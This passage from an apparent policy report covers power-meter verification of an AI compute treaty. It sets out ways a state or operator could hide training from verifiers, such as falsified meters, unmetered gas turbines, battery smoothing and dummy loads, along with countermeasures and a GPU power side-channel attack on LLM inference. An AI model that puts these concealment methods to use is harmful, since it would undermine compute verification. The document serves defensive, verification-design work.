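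The draft treaty permits small training runs, so an alarm at a site with an approved fine-tuning job may be caused by that job, a prohibited run or both. For an automatic declaration, the meter could record when a training-like rhythm started and stopped. The operator would then have to match each period with a declared job, and inspectors could investigate any left unexplained.

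## Tampered meters, unmetered supply and energy storage

Methods based on power readings assume that the meter is accurate, that it records all the electricity reaching the chips, and that nothing between the meter and the chips changes the pattern of power use. These assumptions can fail in four ways, and each needs its own remedy. For example, a perfect seal on the meter does not help detect electricity from a generator that bypasses it.

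| Problem | Example | Fields it corrupts | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading | The meter records 95 MW when the site draws 100 MW | Energy, and any chip count or capacity estimated from it | Seals, a second meter, a heat balance |
| Unmetered supply | The meter is accurate, but a gas turbine also feeds the chips | The same fields | Fuel records, heat, satellite images, inspection |
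| Reshaped load | The meter covers all supply, but a battery or dummy load changes the pattern or amount | Kind of work, and sometimes chip count | A meter on the storage or behind it, inspection |
| Missing site or chips | The verifier has no meter there at all | Every field | Chip sales records, intelligence, inspection |

### False readings

If the meter at the 100 MW example site read 5% low, it would hide 5 MW, enough for about 3,300 H100s with their servers and cooling. The verifier would not detect a constant error by comparing one month with the next. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats meter error as random noise that averages out over a long recording, but a deliberate bias would not. In the study's worst case, where an A100 draws 388.5 watts, a reading 5% too low would leave enough energy for further hidden 8-bit operations equal to 12% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

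Falsifying a meter probably costs little compared with the chips behind it, so the main deterrent is the risk of discovery. Seals and cameras increase that risk, and nuclear inspectors use both. But an intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the meter since an inspector sealed it, so the inspector also has to test the meter's accuracy when it is installed.

A second meter elsewhere in the supply provides a check on the first, but untampered meters also disagree. At Meta's 150 MW site, Ardestani and colleagues found that power readings from the rack power supplies were consistently too high, so they corrected them using sensors in the panels that feed the racks. A verifier should therefore establish the normal ratio between two meters and investigate when it changes.

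A heat balance, which estimates power from the heat the chips give off, does not depend on electricity meters at all. In a water-cooled building, the verifier can measure how much heat the water carries away:

heat removed (MW) = water flow (tonnes per second) × 4.19 × temperature rise (°C)

Two tonnes of water a second, warmed by 10°C, carry away about 84 MW of heat, close to the example site's IT load of 83.3 MW. If the electricity meters recorded only 70 MW, the verifier would have to explain a 14 MW gap, which could come from a false reading or an unmetered supply. A heat measurement with a 3% error could still miss about 2,000 H100s, and it would be much harder to make in an air-cooled building, such as those at Meta's site.

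Cryptocurrency mining gives some evidence of how often people try to hide a computing load from a meter. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national electricity company had found nearly 14,000 premises stealing power for mining since 2020, at a cost of about US$1.1 billion. The average loss of about $80,000 per premises would pay for a 90 kW load for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a small load, but it is several times the 19 kW that corresponds to the draft treaty's 16-chip cut-off.

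Heat has exposed some of these schemes. In 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit after a drone showed that it was unusually hot. They expected a cannabis farm but found about 100 mining computers on a supply that bypassed the meter. Utilities can also look for unmetered use by comparing the energy leaving a substation with the total on their customers' meters.

These cases show that such schemes are common and that investigators find many of them, but they don't show what share investigators find. The comparison with a treaty is also imperfect, because miners steal electricity to save money, which gives the utility a strong reason to look for them. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could pay for all its electricity and tell a state-owned utility not to look.

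### Electricity that bypasses the meter

A site with its own generators can have an accurate, sealed utility meter and still use far more power than the meter records. The best-documented example is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI (now called SpaceXAI) announced in June 2024. According to a legal notice from Earthjustice, an environmental law group preparing to sue the company, members of the public discovered within a few months of the announcement that 35 gas turbines without permits were powering the site.

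The company placed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its second data centre, Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone images from late January 2026 that show 15 unpermitted turbines running there, out of 27 on the site. Rozier reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* that the number then rose to 46. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that Mississippi issued an air permit for on-site generation in March.

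The permit left the number of turbines unclear. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited emails from regulators that put the number at 59. By the end of that month, the company had agreed with the state to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

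None of these reports suggests that xAI wanted to mislead anyone about its chips, but the turbines would have had the same effect on a power-based declaration as deliberate concealment. If the 15 turbines in the January images averaged 10 MW each, they could have powered about 98,000 H100s without that electricity appearing in any utility reading. A verifier who relied on air permits or the company's own count would have missed many of the turbines. Inspecting only the land around the chips would not have been enough either, since Rozier reports that the turbines supplied data centres in another state.

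Colossus 2 has since begun drawing power from the regional grid, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). An analyst with only utility data could have mistaken this for several hundred thousand new chips, although some of those chips had been running on turbines for months.

Dedicated generation is becoming more common because developers do not want to wait for grid connections. Data centres worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating in March 2026 and about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). In August, Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 GW in development in the United States alone. This figure includes plants built mainly for data centres but not necessarily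 on site.

Much of this capacity may never be built. Only 16.9 GW was under construction, and more than half of the data centre projects had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. But even 16.9 GW could power about 11 million H100s. Martos's data covers only US plants of at least 50 MW, so it would not include a small generator for a hidden cluster.

Such a generator would be affordable. Martos uses a capital cost of $1,375 per kilowatt for simple gas turbines. At that price, the 6 MW needed for 5,000 H100s would cost about $8 million. If the chips cost $25,000 each, the generator would add less than 7% to the cost of buying them. Small units may cost more per kilowatt.

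A generator's fuel supply is harder to hide than the generator itself. A diesel generator that converts 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 38,000 litres a day to produce 6 MW, roughly one road tanker load. A gas generator needs a pipeline connection, which normally has its own meter. The verifier can multiply the energy in the fuel by the generator's efficiency and compare the result with the declared generation.

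For declared sites, the simplest remedy is to put the verifier's meter downstream of the point where grid and generator supplies join. It then records all the power going to the chips, whatever its source. This works only if no other power cable enters the computing halls, which inspectors would have to check when they install the meter and on later visits.

### Why honest operators smooth their power

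The swings in power during training can damage the grid, so utilities want data centres to reduce them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, analysed the power of a large training job on H100 servers and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second (Hz). Long transmission lines tend to oscillate below 1 Hz and neighbouring generators at 1 to 2.5 Hz, so a training job could amplify these oscillations. In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW that lasted until the plant's operators disconnected the plant from the grid.

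The tracker searches only within the range that worries utilities, so an honest operator has good reason to remove the signal a verifier would look for.

Some methods keep the chips busy so that their power never falls far, while others store energy when the chips need little and release it when they need more. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data centre power systems, explains that small energy stores near the racks can absorb the sharpest changes before they reach the rest of the building, while central batteries can serve more equipment over longer periods. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, lists supercapacitors and Tesla's large Megapack batteries among the options. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the storage built into the power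 supplies of the company's GB300 racks.

| Method | Location | Reported cost | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation at Meta | Chip | Under 3% of training speed | No visible training pulses at a 150 MW site |
| Dummy computation in Microsoft's Firefly software | Chip | Under 5% of training speed, plus processor time and energy | Can hold a chip at its full TDP |
| Minimum power setting on NVIDIA's GB200 | Chip | 10.5% more energy in a simulation | Swings of at least 20% of TDP can remain |
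| Capacitors in GB300 power supplies | Rack | Not stated | Rapid swings largely gone, momentary peak 30% lower |
| *EasyRider* battery and filter | Rack | $0.35 per watt | Changes no faster than 10% of rated power per second |

The *EasyRider* results come from a 10 kW prototype, less than a tenth of the power of a modern AI rack.

### How storage hides the training rhythm

Take the earlier training run that alternates between 10 MW for 0.7 seconds and 7 MW for 0.3 seconds. To keep the grid supply constant at the 9.1 MW average, a battery must add 0.9 MW during the high phase and absorb 2.1 MW during the low phase:

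power to the chips = power from the grid + power from storage

The battery releases 0.63 megajoules in each cycle, or about 0.18 kilowatt-hours. A few laptop batteries hold that much energy but could not deliver it fast enough. Hiding a one-second rhythm therefore requires megawatts of power capacity but very little stored energy.

NVIDIA's capacitors hold 65 joules per chip, enough to supply 1 kW for 65 milliseconds. That is long enough to soften a sudden change in power but much shorter than a 0.3-second low-power phase, so some of the power swing in a one-second training cycle should remain. The GB200's minimum power setting also leaves swings that a verifier might detect.

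*EasyRider* would weaken the rhythm much more. Its design equations imply that it shrinks a 1 Hz swing by a factor of about 63, which would reduce the 3 MW swing in the example to about 48 kW, or 0.5% of the load. For the hypothetical site with 1,000 H100s and 1 MW of IT load, the equipment would cost about $350,000. *EasyRider* puts the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a modern AI rack and estimates that the batteries would last 10 to 60 years.

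If storage works as calculated, it would add far less overhead than the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues tested, which needed 93% more computation.

The tracker might still detect a weakened rhythm. Smoothing also weakens neighbouring frequencies, so the rhythm would stand out from them until other sources of noise dominated. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the background in a training recording had about 1,000 times the power of the meter's own noise. At 1 Hz, *EasyRider* would reduce that background roughly 4,000-fold, leaving it below the meter noise. The rhythm is stronger than the background and might remain detectable, but variations from cooling equipment and other loads outside the smoothing system could also mask it.

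Storage affects total metered energy much less than peak draw. A battery must recharge, and every cycle wastes a little energy, so over a month the meter would record slightly more than it would without the battery. A 100 MWh battery could hide 10 MW of consumption for ten hours, but the site would have to take that energy from the grid before or afterwards. A verifier who estimates the number of chips from peak draw should therefore also use average draw over long periods.

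### Where another meter restores the rhythm

A verifier can still recover the hidden signal because, by the equation above, the battery's power has to rise and fall with the training if the grid supply stays flat. Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest putting a meter on the battery itself, or between the battery and the chips, where the load still has its original pattern. Either meter would need to be as fast as the facility meter it supplements.

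The number of meters needed depends on where the storage is. Meta's 150 MW site has five buildings with four halls each, and three main switchboards per hall. If the storage were upstream of the switchboards, 60 meters could cover the whole site. If it were inside the racks, the verifier might need a meter for each of about 2,300 racks of chips. For storage inside a rack's power supply, as in the GB300, the meter would also have to be inside the rack, much closer to equipment the operator considers sensitive.

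Moving the meter closer to the chip does not help against dummy computation, because the dummy work flattens the chip's own power draw. At Meta, this work can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200. A meter beside the chip would record the combined power of the training and the dummy work. A fast probe might distinguish them, since such probes could detect training mixed with inference, but nobody has published a test on a chip running this kind of smoothing software.

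An agreement could require operators to declare their storage and smoothing software in the same way as their chips. The verifier could then record the site's power draw with the smoothing on and off. Operators could keep using the storage they had declared to protect the grid, and any undeclared storage would be a reason for an inspection.

### Dummy loads and adjustable overhead

Dummy loads inflate chip counts estimated from power use, which could help a state exaggerate its capacity or claim a larger share under a quota based on existing chips. They could also help an operator hide chips later. If a dummy load at a site has always drawn 6 MW, replacing it with 5,000 undeclared H100s would not change the meter reading.

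Wasting 6 MW for a year would cost about $5.3 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a government could easily afford. A heat balance would not reveal the dummy load, because the load produces as much heat as the chips would. Inspectors would have to trace where the power goes, or meter each circuit and compare its power draw with the equipment it supplies.

An operator could also hide work, less obviously, in the power attributed to fans, cooling and idle chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* warns against measuring this overhead once and subtracting it from every later reading. The operator could reduce the overhead after the measurement and use the power this frees for hidden work. Measuring the overhead more accurately at another site would not prevent this. The verifier needs readings from the monitored site throughout the period, or rules about which idle settings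 the operator may use.

### Undeclared sites and the case for tracking chips

Meters cannot help if the verifier does not know the building exists. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that a verifier should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably detect a cluster of 5,000 H100s. It would need 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. In 2024, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, so a state could put the chips in an existing building. The US Navy also has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. Cooling equipment might reveal the cluster, but some H100s use ordinary air cooling. Detection also gets harder as chips become more efficient. They cite an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year, so computing capacity that needed 6 MW in 2024 would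 need only 2.3 MW in 2026.

Their other arguments are practical. AI accounted for less than 20% of data centre power use in 2024, so a search for data centres would mostly find sites without AI chips. Some of these sites run classified government networks, and states would resist inspections there. The chip supply chain, by contrast, passes through fewer than 20 advanced factories. Monitors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it through later sales.

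The opposing argument is that the largest sites are too conspicuous to hide. Scher and Thiergart call a site with 100,000 H100s "likely detectable". It would need about 120 MW, and analysts regularly estimate the power of sites this large from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Residents, public records and journalists with a thermal camera all helped reveal the turbines in Memphis and Southaven, which supports this view. But those sites were in a country with a free press and open records, and a military base in a closed state would offer far fewer clues.

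The protection an agreement gets from the visibility of large sites depends on how much computation the agreement allows. The table compares the draft treaty's prohibition threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report training runs. Its figures assume H100s at 40% utilisation and 1.2 kW per chip.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
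|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 MW | 59 days | 16 years |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 6 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

The visibility of large sites helps protect a limit of 10²⁶, because a state that wanted to exceed it quickly would need either a conspicuous site or many small ones working together. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each carry out one large run, and they think a state could accept a 30% increase in cost to do this. The draft treaty's limit is much lower, and a single 6 MW site would be enough to exceed it. A search for large buildings would then offer little protection, so the verifier would depend on chip records.

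Chip tracking also has gaps, including chips sold before tracking began and chips made in an undeclared factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centre construction too. They think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able than states to build in secret, but that an international agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips.

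## Equipment to install and the steps from readings to a report

A verifier could use the meters a site already has, install its own on every row of racks, or measure each chip. The table compares these three levels for the 100 MW example site. If the site's 65,400 H100s are in eight-chip servers, with four servers to a rack and 20 racks to a row, there are about 100 rows, each with 640 chips and drawing 816 kW at full load. Two separate feeds supply each row, so it keeps running if one fails.

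| | Existing meters | Verifier's own meters | Signed telemetry or chip probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Data links to the utility and UPS meters | About 200 row meters, plus one on each incoming supply | Chips that sign their readings, or a probe for each chip |
| What it adds | Energy totals and IT load | Power by row, and the rhythm of training | Chip identities, and the kind of work on each chip |
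| Rough price | Thousands of dollars at a small site | $0.6–2 million for the row meters alone | No market price |
| Retrofit | No power shutdown for the data links | One feed at a time, or at a yearly shutdown | New chips or redesigned servers |
| Not yet on sale | Nothing essential | A fast, sealed meter that both sides have vetted | Signed usage readings, and probes built for permanent use |

### Using the meters already there

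At the lowest level, the operator authorises the utility to share its readings and gives the verifier a link to the site's UPS meters, which measure the IT load separately from cooling. The *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (Better Buildings Solution Center, 2017), from a US Department of Energy programme, cites an estimate of about $3,000 to connect existing meters. This rises to $17,000 if the site also needs a new main meter, a data connection for its UPS and a heat meter on its cooling water. A 100 MW site would cost more because it has many more UPS units than a typical data centre.

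According to the guide, timestamps from different metering systems often don't match. If one of two meters has a clock that is a minute late when the site's power changes by 10 MW, their 15-minute averages could differ by 0.67 MW, equivalent to about 440 H100s. The software that combines the meters' data has to correct such offsets before comparing the readings.

This level is best suited to tracking a site's total consumption. *M&V Guidelines* (Traber, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), which advises US federal agencies on checking promised energy savings, describes whole-building measurement as more practical in data centres than in offices, because the load is steadier and more of the subsystems have meters. However, it covers ordinary federal data centres, and the load at AI sites varies much more. The UPS meters also belong to the operator, so inspectors would have to test them and trace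 the cables around them.

### Verifier-owned meters on every feed and row

A typical submeter has current transformers, which clip around the supply cables, and a connection that measures voltage. The meter multiplies current by voltage to get power and sends the result to a gateway, a small computer that collects readings from many meters.

The General Services Administration, which manages US federal buildings, tested low-cost meters priced at about $200 to $250 per measuring point (GSA, 2024). Standard current transformers have an error of 2%, and the more accurate ones 0.5%. Wireless clamps that need no voltage connection are the easiest to fit, but their error exceeds 10%. On the example site's IT load, a 10% error would be 8.3 MW, more than 5,000 H100s draw.

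These low-cost meters are also too small for a row of AI servers. GSA specifies a range of up to 1,000 amps, but a fully loaded row draws about 1,140 amps at 415 volts, a common supply voltage in data centres. Either feed must be able to carry the full current if the other fails. The Better Buildings guide lists a permanent, accurate power meter at $3,000 to $10,000, so 200 of them would cost $0.6 million to $2 million at 2017 prices. That is about 0.1% of the cost of the site's chips, at $25,000 per chip.

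The data connection may cost more than the meter. *Estimated Quantitative Cost Range Analysis for Installation of Phasor Measurement Units* (2021), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, estimates that installing one of these fast, synchronised instruments at a transmission station costs 50,000 to 300,000 Canadian dollars in total. The instrument itself accounts for only about 5% of this, while communications and cybersecurity account for most of it. Row meters could share one network inside the building, which should keep their extra costs much lower.

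Electricians normally have to switch off a circuit before they fit a meter to it. If each row of servers has two power feeds, they can work on one while the other supplies the servers. At a site without this redundancy, they may have to wait for the yearly maintenance shutdown, so the retrofit could take up to a year. The installation itself took six hours for six electrical loads in one GSA trial, though industrial circuits would take longer.

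Recognising training requires meters that take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and whose clocks agree closely. If the power draw of two rows rises and falls together once a second but their meters' clocks differ by half a second, the highs in one recording line up with the lows in the other, and adding the two hides the rhythm. Keeping the clocks within about 50 milliseconds of each other would avoid this, and ordinary network timekeeping can achieve it. The verifier should supply the time signal, because an operator who controlled it could misalign the recordings.

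The verifier needs a tamper-evident enclosure and a signature on every reading, while the operator needs to know that the meter is not a device for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices and dismantle a random sample. The operator could also physically restrict how much data the meters send. Nuclear inspectors read instruments on site while the facility's owner supervises. This is safer than a network link, but the declaration would be only as current as the last visit. A short, signed, fixed-length message sent once a day might be an acceptable compromise.

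For maintenance, the Better Buildings guide recommends connecting a portable meter to the same circuit and comparing its reading with the value on the final screen, which tests every step between the circuit and the screen. The verifier can also add up the row meters and compare the total with the main IT meter. Inspectors would repeat both checks, examine the seals and look for new cables.

All the components of such a meter exist, but no product seems to combine them. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone still has to design or identify.

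### Signed telemetry and probes at the chips

Signed telemetry would be the cheapest option to operate because the sensors are already in the chips. But no chip yet signs its usage readings in a way that would satisfy the three safeguards Rahman and Tajdari call for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that could verifiably report the amount of computation and a cluster's layout and location, but it presents open research questions rather than a finished design.

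Adding such features to existing chips may be impossible. Replacing the example site's H100s, which NVIDIA's monitoring service cannot attest, would cost about $1.6 billion. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

Clamp-on current probes don't require trusted chips, but they are hard to fit. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped theirs around the supply cable of a plug-in card. The H100s in NVIDIA's eight-chip servers draw power through a shared circuit board, so they have no separate cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip precisely may require a redesigned server with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Even at $200 to $250 each, GSA's figure for a simple submeter, 65,400 sensors would cost $13 million to $16 million, not counting changes to the servers.

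A probe of this kind would not replace a row meter. It responds only to changes between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz, so it cannot measure energy or directly follow a one-second training cycle. At the original rate of 10 million two-byte samples a second, it would also generate 1.7 terabytes per chip per day. At 38,000 samples a second, which gave almost the same accuracy, the whole site would still generate about 430 terabytes a day. A computer near the rack would have to analyse the recordings and keep only the results.

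Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. The draft treaty would already provide this, since Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start with ongoing physical access to chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later reduce the number of inspections.

### The steps from readings to a declaration

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for turning these readings into a declaration. One could work as follows:

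1. Inspectors count the servers, check a random sample of serial numbers and trace the power cables. At a new site, they could also compare the building with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.
2. The operator submits a list of every chip's serial number and UUID, with its server and row.
3. Inspectors measure each row's power with the chips idle and at full load, which gives an expected range.
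4. The operator gives the 14 days' notice that the draft treaty requires before moving any chips, stating which chips will move, when and where.
5. Software compares the list with the latest telemetry, each row's power with its expected range, and the sum of the row meters with the main IT meter.
6. The software flags any difference that a notice does not explain.
7. An analyst asks the operator for an explanation and, if necessary, sends inspectors.
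8. The verifier signs an updated declaration, which lists unexplained absences as missing chips instead of deleting them.

The expected range should come from measurements. Traber and colleagues warn that manufacturers often quote efficiency for a single standard condition that may not match actual use. They also recommend documenting the installed and operating loads and updating the model when either changes. In this procedure, an accepted transfer would automatically change the expected range.

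Because workloads vary, a reading within that range is weak evidence that all the chips are present. A reading above the range suggests undeclared equipment, and one near zero suggests that servers are off or gone.

### When 5,000 chips leave the example site

Suppose the operator removes 5,000 chips in 625 servers. They fill seven rows and 65 of the 80 server positions in an eighth.

If the notice is honest, the register marks the 5,000 chips as due to leave. On the stated day, the servers stop reporting, power draw in seven rows falls to almost zero, and the eighth row loses 81% of its full-load power. The site's maximum expected power falls from 100 MW to 92.4 MW. The register lists the chips as in transit until inspectors check a sample at the destination. The verifier then signs an update showing 60,400 chips at the old site and 5,000 at the new one.

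If the operator gives no notice, the equipment may produce exactly the same readings, but the register contains nothing to explain them.

| Signal | Reading after an unannounced removal | How it could miss the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Up to 7.6 MW lower | Other chips take over the work |
| Row meters | Eight rows drop within a minute | Other equipment draws the same power, or the missing servers come from many rows |
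| Telemetry | 5,000 identities missing from the next inventory, due within five minutes | The operator forges the reports |
| Signed chip identities | 5,000 chips fail to answer a new request | The operator relays requests to the chips' new location |
| Random inspection | A 90% chance of finding a missing chip in a sample of 29 | No inspection takes place, or the chips return first |

Row meters are much less effective if the missing servers come from all over the site. Each row would then lose about six of its 80 servers, and its full-load power would fall by less than 8%. Ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that drop. A scheduled full-load test would reveal it, unless other equipment drew the missing power.

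The software could flag the missing identities within minutes, but it should not report them as a violation, because a power failure in eight rows or a fault in the reporting software could look the same. The analyst would first ask the operator, then check whether the affected rows still had voltage, and then send inspectors with a list of serial numbers.

Inspection is very effective against a removal this large. If 5,000 of 65,400 chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one by checking *n* at random is approximately:

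1 − (1 − 5,000 ÷ 65,400)ⁿ

This chance of detection reaches 90% with 29 chips checked and 99% with 58. Sampling is much less practical for small removals. If 16 chips were missing, which is the draft treaty's cut-off for a cluster, inspectors would need to check about 8,800 to have a 90% chance of finding a missing one. The main benefit of the meters and telemetry is that the verifier knows when and where to look.

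Ordinary faults also make a 16-chip threshold impractical for automatic alarms. If 0.5% of the site's servers were off on a typical day, 41 servers with 328 chips would be missing from the telemetry. The software could flag the sudden loss of a large group immediately, but request an explanation for an individual server only if it is still missing after a week.

### The burden of false alarms

The search for training would produce many more alarms than the inventory would. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, one meter raises about three false alarms a day, and 200 row meters would raise 576. If an analyst took half an hour to check each one, the example site alone would need 36 analysts working eight-hour days.

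The verifier can reduce false alarms by combining evidence over time, most simply by counting alarms. If the windows are independent, a meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would raise ten or more false alarms in a day less than once in 1,000 days. Kimpson and colleagues tested a similar counting rule and got two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. The rule requires the verifier to fix the observation period in advance, and it detected fewer hidden runs than another of their tests, which multiplies the evidence from successive windows.

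If the verifier restarted the multiplying test daily, its 0.1% false-alarm limit per meter would allow about one false alarm every five days across 200 meters. To keep the limit for the whole site at 0.1% a day, the verifier could raise the threshold from 1,000 to 200,000. If each window multiplied the evidence by five, the higher threshold would take eight windows to reach instead of five, or 40 minutes instead of 25.

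A verifier can also check whether ten or more of the 200 meters raise an alarm in the same window. If false alarms in different rows were independent, this would happen by chance only about once every three months, but they are unlikely to be fully independent because the rows share cooling, power equipment and customers. A large synchronised training run should affect many more than ten meters. However, this check would miss a run confined to a few rows, and a permitted job spread across many rows could trigger it.

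Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole data centres, not individual rows, so their detection rates may not apply to row meters. Each meter would need its own threshold. If no recordings without training are available to set it, the researchers suggest generating artificial ones from the site's own data. The verifier would then have to check that the artificial recordings resembled the site's permitted work.

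### Confidentiality and what could stay on site

The same readings could expose information that operators and their customers want to protect. A facility's power draw shows roughly how busy it is, so a competitor might learn when a company started a training run or how demand for its service was changing. If customers had their own rows, readings from each row could reveal individual customers' activity.

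Chip-level data can reveal much more. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied language models that compress earlier parts of a conversation into a fixed-size memory. They ran one on part of a shared NVIDIA A100 and read the whole chip's power draw from an account without administrator rights. The readings let them infer the age of the person whose text the model had processed earlier, even though the later requests contained only public text.

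The attack required favourable conditions, in which the attacker knew the model, could send repeated requests to the session and had calibrated the method on labelled examples. A meter that measures the combined power of thousands of chips should reveal far less, but chip-level telemetry needs strict access controls.

Fu and colleagues also describe Energon, an earlier attack that identified a model's family and design settings from NVML power and temperature readings. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, which protects customers' data while a chip processes it. A treaty that required telemetry from every chip would conflict with that advice. One solution would be a separate channel readable only by the verifier's sealed equipment, but this channel would have to be part of the chip's security design.

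Most of the raw data could stay on site. A sealed computer could analyse the readings there and send only the results:

| Data | Where it could stay |
|---|---|
| Chip count, model and site | In the declaration |
| Chip identities | In a restricted register |
| Energy totals | In the declaration, as monthly figures |
| Detailed power readings | On site, in sealed storage |
| Utilisation, memory and temperature | On site, deleted after analysis unless there is a flag |
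| Customer names and job records | With the operator, for use in an investigation |
| Unexplained discrepancies | In a confidential message to the verifier |

The operator would want to inspect the sealed computer's software, while the verifier would want to keep its classifier secret. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some technical details for vetting and keeping others confidential. Limiting the size of the outgoing message would also help, because even without seeing all the code, the operator could be confident that the computer was not sending out a model or customer data.

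The verifier would still need some raw recordings to settle disputes. At 20 readings a second and two bytes each, the 200 row meters would produce about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so 90 days would fit on a single small drive. Each side could hold part of the encryption key, and the two would open the recordings together only when the operator contested a flag.
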